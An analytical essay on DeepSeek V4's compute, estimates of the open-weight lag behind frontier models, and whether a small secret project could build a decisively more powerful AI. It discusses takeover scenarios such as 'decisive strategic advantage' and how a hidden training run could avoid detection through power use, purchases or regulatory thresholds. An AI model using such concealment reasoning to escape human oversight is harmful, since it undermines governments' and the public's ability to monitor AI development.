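DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in late April 2026 in two versions, the larger Pro and the smaller Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the number of active parameters and training tokens, so the rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token applies again. For V4-Pro, that is 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column shows what pre-training would cost at the speed and price of V3's run.

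| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOP | Cost at V3's speed and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.3 million |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $4.0 million |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | $15.7 million |

V4-Pro therefore took about three times as much computing as V3. Training it on the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have taken more than five months. The actual amount of computing was probably higher than the table shows, because the rule of six leaves out attention, and DeepSeek trained V4 on texts of up to a million tokens.

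V4's training also went less smoothly. DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved version of V3, but V4's prediction error jumped repeatedly, and returning to a saved version did not prevent further jumps. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the experts, which the choice of experts seemed to make worse. Capping those values helped, as did choosing each token's experts with slightly older parameters. The second remedy slowed training by about 20%, so DeepSeek used it only after the error jumped. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why either remedy works.

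The extra computing mostly improved factual knowledge, as DeepSeek's tests of the base models show:

| Test | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (factual knowledge) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
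| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

V4-Pro's factual scores are about twice V3.2's, which fits the explanation DeepSeek gave in December. But the number of parameters seems to matter more than the amount of training text. V4-Flash trained on nearly as many tokens as V4-Pro but has less than a fifth as many parameters, and it hardly improved on V3.2 on short factual questions.

V4-Flash is the better example of a cheap model. Its base version beat V3.2's on 17 of 24 tests, although its pre-training took about a quarter less compute than V3's. DeepSeek reports that, with long reasoning, V4-Flash roughly matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on reasoning tests. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes how the company later updated the model by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning normally costs far less than another pre-training run.

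Even V4-Pro's training run was small beside those of the leading American models. Its pre-training used slightly less compute than the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, from May 2024. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 50 times as much as V4-Pro's. Most leading labs do not disclose their training compute, and Grok 4 may have been unusually large. But xAI had passed 10²⁶ FLOP with Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed that level by the start of 2027.

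Epoch AI also found that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would have grown 8.5-fold in the 16 months between V3 and V4. DeepSeek's grew threefold, so the company was falling further behind in compute.

### How far behind V4-Pro was

DeepSeek wrote that V4-Pro's results on reasoning tests suggested it was "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the leading models. It did better on those tests than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but slightly worse than their successors, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, V4-Pro did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier, and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

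The newsletter ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) said the gap "feels further" than that. It also quoted Chinese reviewers who liked V4's broad programming knowledge but found that it sometimes forgot details in large projects. The publication BusinessAlert thought V4 was unlikely to play a leading role in real programming work.

CAISI (2026) measured a lag of about eight months. Its tests included two that developers could not have seen in full: PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite programs in another language, and a restricted set of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The differences between tests are large:

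| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

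CAISI combined such results with a method from school testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4-Pro has 800 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

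By this measure, V4-Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Yet DeepSeek had reported in December that V3.2, a weaker model, performed about as well as GPT-5. CAISI noted that V4-Pro's scores in DeepSeek's own report would put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which may have an interest in a Chinese model doing badly, but the agency says it committed to the set of tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, so it probably set the model up properly. However, CAISI weighted five fields equally, and two of them, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, had only one test each in the comparison above. V4-Pro did badly on both, and CAISI estimated its cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks. A different weighting could have produced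 a shorter lag.

Other estimates were lower. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many tests in its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4-Pro 52 points, behind GPT-5.5 with 60 and also behind two other Chinese models with 54. The blogger yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used this index to calculate that V4-Pro was just 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap for any open-weight model on his chart. In cybersecurity, the British government's AI Security Institute found V4-Pro similar to closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

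| Estimate for V4-Pro | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's scores, as CAISI reads them | tests DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis' index | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's own judgement | reasoning tests | 3–6 months |
| AISI | cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | five fields, including non-public tests | about 8 months |

This spread is typical of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put their lag at roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or the private tests may cover more skills in which open models are weak. Either way, the higher estimates probably better predict how V4-Pro would do on unfamiliar work. V4-Pro was therefore perhaps six to eight months behind. V3 had been about six months behind, so DeepSeek had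 roughly kept its place or slipped a little.

### What it took DeepSeek to stay close

V4 came out much later than many people expected. ChinaTalk translated a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, whose unnamed sources said that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025. The company was trying to move its training from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's at the time, and its staff disagreed about the direction of the work. ChinaTalk concluded that DeepSeek eventually trained V4 on Nvidia chips, though it adapted the finished model to run on Huawei's.

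A shortage of money and chips also limited what DeepSeek could do. According to 36Kr, the shortage was the main reason DeepSeek put off training a model that generates images. When DeepSeek launched V4-Pro, it warned that it could serve only a limited number of users until Huawei delivered more chips later in the year.

The Shanghai news site The Paper listed core researchers who had left DeepSeek for Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai. The departures affected its work on language models, agents and image processing.

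In mid-April 2026, DeepSeek opened itself to outside investors, 36Kr reported. It needed money to train larger models and to keep and hire researchers. Liang had earlier discussed an exclusive investment with the head of a large company but refused to give up a 20% stake. DeepSeek's independence from investors had become a weakness, since its rivals had revenue, rich parent companies or, like MiniMax and Z.ai, a stock market listing. ChinaTalk blamed DeepSeek's loss of its lead over Chinese rivals on Liang's decision not to build a business after R1.

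Most of this account comes from anonymous insiders, and it does not show that a lean lab must fall behind. DeepSeek added to its own difficulties by trying to train on Huawei's chips, partly because of political expectations. ChinaTalk says other Chinese labs relied on smuggled chips and Nvidia chips in foreign data centres.

DeepSeek is still lean compared with OpenAI, which alone used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. DeepSeek could not serve all the demand for its best model. But it is enormous compared with a university group or an ordinary start-up. To train V4 as an agent, it built a system that can run hundreds of thousands of isolated test computers at once on a single cluster.

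### Moonshot and the labs that did not keep up

Moonshot AI, the Chinese start-up that makes the Kimi models, is the clearest case of another small lab staying close. It started in March 2023, four months before DeepSeek became a separate company. In November 2025 it released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis ranked the model as the strongest from any developer other than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, but it came only 14th on Epoch AI's index.

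Moonshot announced its next flagship, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4-Pro and four times as many as V3. By scaling01's count, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose and published, and beat Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best released model, on 12.

Nathan Lambert thought Moonshot's K3 had cut the gap to the frontier from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he wrote that DeepSeek had got close with R1 by switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies, while Moonshot did so by scaling up and improving everything labs already knew to be important, including data, algorithms and training environments. Moonshot's route offers fewer shortcuts to a lab with little money, though the amount of computing used to train K3 can't be worked out from its total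 parameter count.

K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer still. Willison reported that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 with 53 each. These scores cannot be compared with older ones because Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in its index. K2 Thinking scored 67 in 2025, while its successor K2.6 scored only 54 the following April.

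Moonshot undercut its rivals far less than DeepSeek had with R1. Its K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Opus 5.5. DeepSeek's prices had risen too, from $2.20 for R1 to $3.48 for V4-Pro. CAISI found that V4-Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, depending on the test.

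Moonshot's success is weak evidence of a typical small lab's chances. Lag estimates are based on the best open-weight model at the time, so they can stay short even if most developers drop out. Of the 324 open-weight models yaroslavvb tracked, only 23 were better than every open model before them. Even DeepSeek, which led the open-weight models in January 2025, had lost that lead to Moonshot by the end of 2026.

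A large budget does not guarantee a model close to the frontier either. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was the best American open-weight model, but it was about three months further behind the frontier than K3.1 Pro.

### The lag in late 2026

The figures for Ergo and K3.1 Pro come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* To avoid the problem of changing tests, Raschka used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he looked up the first closed model on public sale that had scored at least as high. The lag is the time between the two releases:

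| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

K3.1 Pro scored 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points.

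This method favors the follower, because the closed model used as the starting point may have scored well above the open one. For example, Llama's 71 days start at the release of GPT-4o, and R1's 130 days start at the release of o1-preview. On the other hand, Raschka counted from the publication of the weights, and Moonshot was already selling access to K3.1 Pro before then.

Epoch AI's general index shows a slightly longer lag, averaging four months since January 2026. The average score gap was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart. So the four-month figure may understate the gap in ability, as lags measured on release days tend to do.

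Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. The task length closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Mozilla's trend for open models was faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Small changes in either trend would alter this forecast a great deal, and Mozilla has a stake in the result because it campaigns for open software.

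The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In May 2026 Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, though Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 appeared only ten weeks later. In July AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index and found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

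| Estimate | Field | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December | general | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January | general | best at each time | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September | length of tasks | trend | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July | cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October | cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Raschka's estimate of three months and Barry's of six to seven are compatible. Much of the difference probably comes from the field being measured, since the gap is four months on Epoch AI's general index and six to seven on its cybersecurity index. Timing also matters, because Barry's comparison used an older open-weight model. Epoch AI published the analysis on 16 October, almost three weeks before Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro.

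These estimates cover only released models. A model that lags by half a year can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

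## What this implies for a small or secret project

People who worry about advanced AI have long disagreed over whether a small group, perhaps working in secret, could suddenly build a system far more powerful than anyone else's. Those who think it couldn't often argue that training the best models takes more chips, electricity and money than a small group could obtain or hide. V3 cast doubt on that argument by coming close to the frontier with a training run on only 2,048 chips.

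V3 suggests that a project could reach a level of ability that others have already reached without attracting much attention. It is much weaker evidence that such a project could overtake the leaders, because they can apply the same efficiency gains to far more chips.

### The small team in theory

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). He meant that it would take weeks or hours, and he thought the resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around. The project that built it could be small, since the AI would do most of the work. Hanson doubted that one project could get so far ahead of the many others in the world, which trade and copy ideas.

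In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a few months' head start could give a project a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as a lead big enough for complete world domination. But he expected the successful project to be well funded, so the book gives only limited support to the idea that a few people in a basement could gain such a lead.

In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) online discussion of that chapter, one argument was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pointed out that even then it would produce a modest share of world output. Another participant objected that a project would not need to out-produce the whole economy if it could overpower the world's armies or steal what it needed. Christiano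 replied that this again depended on a rapid and unexpected jump in ability. Grace added that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its progress comes from outside the project, so everyone else should be improving about as fast.

Steven Byrnes still defends the small-team view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that today's language models lack a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that someone will eventually discover. His evidence is the human cortex, a learning algorithm that nobody yet understands and that can do things language models cannot. He guesses that training such an AI to human level would require about one gaming graphics card. Getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research. Tens of thousands of groups could then afford to try. Byrnes acknowledges that the great majority of AI safety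 researchers disagree.

Those who disagree mostly expect progress to continue as it has over the past decade, with better models needing more computing power. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He thought it was possible to hide $1 billion of activity but hardly possible to hide $10 billion.

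### Why V3 makes a hidden project more plausible

V3 took less than a tenth of the GPU-hours of Llama 3.1 405B and came from a little-known company. If training costs keep falling fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, training a model at V3's level will cost a 64th as much by the end of 2027. That is about $87,000, enough to rent 32 chips for eight weeks at V3's rental prices.

A small group can also skip pre-training by downloading a model with open weights. DeepSeek needed only 147,000 GPU-hours to turn V3-Base into R1. Later evidence suggests that training done after pre-training accounts for a large part of AI progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models were equally good at predicting text. Their scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95%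 confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

But many of those gains came from well-equipped companies, and if a group starts from a public model, all its rivals can download the same one. Open models trail the leaders by months, so the group would need a private improvement large enough to close that gap.

DeepSeek also published its models and methods, and Amodei writes that Anthropic noticed V3 immediately, a month before investors did. A project that published nothing would be harder to spot, but it would lose the outside testing and job applicants that publishing brings.

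### How visible a run like V3's would be

The electricity used by V3's cluster gives a rough idea of how hard such a run would be to hide. DeepSeek has not published the figure, so this estimate relies on typical hardware:

- Each H800 module uses up to 700 watts, which comes to 1.4 megawatts for 2,048 chips.
- A server with eight such chips can draw about 10.2 kilowatts once its processors, memory and fans are included. The cluster's 256 servers would therefore draw up to 2.6 megawatts.
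- Cooling and power losses might add 30%, for a total of 3.4 megawatts.

That is about as much as 2,800 average American homes use, and many factories use at least as much. It is also close to the 3 megawatts of DeepSeek's older A100 cluster. The true average was probably lower, since servers rarely run at their maximum.

The same 1.66 kilowatts per chip gives these figures for other projects:

| Project | Chips | Estimated power |
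|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1 | 512 | 0.8 megawatts |
| V3's training run | 2,048 | 3.4 megawatts |
| xAI's Colossus in early 2025, by Amodei's comparison | 100,000–150,000 | 170–250 megawatts |
| One million chips, the low end of Amodei's "millions" | 1,000,000 | 1,700 megawatts |

Nobody would notice V3's cluster from its power use alone. A million-chip cluster would be very hard to conceal because it would need more electricity than a typical nuclear reactor produces. A secretive developer could make a run like V3's even less visible by using fewer chips for longer. With 256 chips, V3's training would draw about 0.4 megawatts but take 15 months, and the leading labs would advance further in that time.

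Purchases might reveal a project sooner than its power use would. Buying the chips used to train V3 would cost about $61 million, and few sellers handle orders of that size. But a project could rent the chips from a cloud company, which would know who the customers were but not necessarily what they were training.

### The European compute threshold

The EU's AI Act uses training compute thresholds to determine which models get the most scrutiny. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose AI if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer has additional duties.

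V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is a third of the higher threshold. V4-Pro's pre-training is estimated at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 3% below that threshold. The estimate leaves out some of the arithmetic and all post-training, so V4-Pro's total is probably above the threshold.

The threshold dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to that. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. They delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, did not suspend or defer the obligations on general-purpose models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, found that they rolled back nothing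 already in force.

As training gets more efficient, a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models. If the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold a year, a typical published estimate, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2026 could match one that would have needed about 47 times as much in mid-2023. Raising the threshold would spare regulators from dealing with dozens of ordinary models, but it would also exempt even more capable ones from the extra duties.

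Neither choice would do much about a secret project. The duties apply to developers who put models on the European market, so a group that kept its model to itself would fall outside the rules even if it used 10²⁶ FLOP. Regulators also depend largely on the developers who are covered to report how much computing they use.

### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out a simple model of what happens when training gets cheaper. The model is adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which made a similar argument about training data.

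In the model, a developer's performance p depends on its investment i in training. Hardware determines how many operations the money buys, f_h(i), and algorithms determine the performance those operations produce, so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Better hardware or algorithms reduce the money needed to reach a given performance (the access effect) and increase the performance a given investment buys (the performance effect).

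Pilz and colleagues gave no numbers, but a scale that Amodei used as an illustration can supply them. On it, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore adds 20 points. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, everyone gains 20 × log₁₀(4), or about 12 points, each year. The table treats the result as a score without an upper limit:

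| Year | Small group, $1 million | Lean lab, $10 million | Leader, $100 million | Leader that triples its spending every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 32 | 52 | 72 | 82 |
| 2 | 44 | 64 | 84 | 103 |
| 3 | 56 | 76 | 96 | 125 |

Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 70 points. Developers reach it in order of spending. The leader with constant spending gets there after ten months, the lean lab after two and a half years, and the small group after a little over four years. The leader that triples its spending gets there in under six months, and its lead over the others keeps growing.

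The same assumptions give a formula for the follower's delay in years: log(leader's budget / follower's budget) / log(yearly improvement). GPT-4o's training took an estimated 3 to 15 times as much computing as V3's. With a fourfold yearly improvement, the formula predicts that V3 would arrive 10 to 23 months later. V3 arrived seven months after GPT-4o, still behind but sooner than predicted, perhaps because DeepSeek found improvements of its own or learned from others.

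Pilz and colleagues discuss several cases in which the leader's advantage matters less. Performance on some tasks can only improve so far. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better-funded developer has almost nothing left to gain. A follower can also do serious harm if attack is easier than defence. Even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model. Some specialized models also need little compute, and the protein predictor AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. A small secret project could therefore be dangerous even if it is far behind the leader.

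In their model, Pilz and colleagues also assume at first that everyone gets every improvement. In practice, they write, the leaders publish less and less, and their methods spread mostly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. DeepSeek published its methods for V3, so labs with far more chips could make the same savings.

A small group could be an exception to this only if it kept a very large improvement to itself. xAI's Grok 4 took about 150 times as much computing to train as V3. A secret project with V3's computing would need a private 150-fold gain in efficiency just to match a leader of that size using the methods of the day.

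### How much computing it takes to find a better method

Whether a small group could make such a discovery depends partly on what the research costs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much pretraining progress can be seen in small experiments. (This is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis.) They trained small models using combinations of publicly known training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

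Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold, or about 44-fold together. This suggests that, at least by this measure, a small group seeking a private 150-fold gain would have to discover more than the whole field published in six years.

The experiments themselves took little compute. The largest used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one of DeepSeek's chips could have done in about eight hours at the speed it reached in V3's training. People have also found improvements with little hardware in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level as fast as possible on eight H100s. According to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of an analysis by METR, participants set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the training time 31-fold. The contest also produced Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters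 that was later used to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

Finding out which discoveries work in a large model is much more expensive. Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less there, because large models have room to learn from poor text as well as good. They also argue that research on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, by preventing failures that appear only as models and clusters grow. DeepSeek's trouble training V4 may be an example. A group limited to small experiments might never encounter such a problem, let alone solve it.

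A few people with a few chips can find a valuable idea, but a large lab is better placed to confirm it and use it at full scale. Muon, for example, became important to frontier-scale models only when companies with big clusters adopted it. Byrnes would reply that this history concerns language models and is weak evidence about a completely different kind of AI. V3 cannot settle that dispute, because it is a language model whose savings came from doing familiar things more efficiently.

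### What the leading labs have not released

Leading labs usually have better models in development than the ones they have released, so a small project would also have to overtake models it cannot see. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind released models. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet two to five months after training it. If that delay is still typical, Kimi K3.1 Pro could have been five to eight months behind the models the leaders had already trained, less any delay in Moonshot's own release.

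OpenAI gave a rare view of this in November 2026, when its chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper contains the prediction-error figures that Cotra and Denain analyzed, including one for an unreleased OpenAI model. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. With natural logarithms, this means the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second. Their calculation excludes the unreleased model, so the acceleration does not depend on it. Mowshowitz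 (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the unreleased model is a further step ahead of GPT-6.2 on the graph, and that GPT-6.2 was itself a huge leap from GPT-5.2.

The faster decline began in February, but OpenAI did not publish these measurements until late November. People had been using many of the models in the meantime, so the progress was not entirely secret. Still, the delay shows that a large lab can know much about its own pace that outsiders have to guess.

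This was less clearly a leap in overall ability. Mowshowitz mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Log-perplexity also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which adds Anthropic's own curve. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of general capability, including Epoch AI's, show no similar break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

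In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user offers a mundane explanation for the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and train on much larger clusters than before. If this is right, the jump came from combining accumulated ideas with a large stock of chips. A small group could accumulate ideas too, but it would not have the chips.

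For these reasons, a sudden secret advance seems more likely inside a large lab than a small one. A large lab does not have to hide its data centres, because their existence is already public and outsiders cannot tell what it is training in them. It can test a new idea at full scale within weeks, and it also knows its rivals' published methods. But it has thousands of employees who may talk or leave, and investors and customers who expect to see new products. These make an advance harder to keep secret for long, though Bostrom's argument requires a lead of only a few months.

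### Two readings of the export controls

The United States uses export controls to try to hold back a whole country by limiting its access to chips. Both sides of the debate about these controls have cited DeepSeek as evidence.

On one reading, US controls on chip sales to China failed. V3 came out only 26 months after they began. Nvidia kept selling there for a year by offering the H800, and DeepSeek may have obtained banned H100s as well. If better software can make up for missing hardware, the controls may mainly encourage Chinese engineers to write better software.

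Amodei argued the reverse, that the controls work but take time. He did not think they were ever meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. DeepSeek's reported chips were mostly legal when it bought them, and he took this as a sign that the government was closing loopholes. If the loopholes had stayed open, he wrote, DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s. He expected the gap in computing to widen greatly with the next generation of clusters. He argued that a million chips would be hard to smuggle, and that China could not build the most powerful systems without them. The United States and its allies might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

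The model by Pilz, Heim and Brown also suggests that controls delay a country rather than stop it. Cutting a country's computing to a tenth of what it would otherwise have delays it by about 20 months if efficiency improves fourfold a year. The country would remain behind the leader but would eventually reach every level of capability the leader had passed.

Amodei's account has weaknesses besides his commercial interest. He claimed that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American AI companies, but OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was probably at least 14 times DeepSeek's. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* objected to the goal of the chip restrictions, which it described as "all powerful American-owned AI as opposed to all powerful Chinese-owned AI", and this objection applies even if the restrictions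 work.

V3 is a poor test of the export controls, because DeepSeek says it trained the model on H800s, which it could have bought legally. DeepSeek later ran short of chips, and its training compute grew more slowly than that of the leading labs, as Amodei predicted. But in December 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the best released American ones. The controls have made computing scarcer for DeepSeek, but there is little evidence so far that they have made Chinese models fall much further behind.

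Export controls offer even less protection against a small project, because V3's chips would cost far less than the $1 billion that Amodei thinks a determined buyer can hide.
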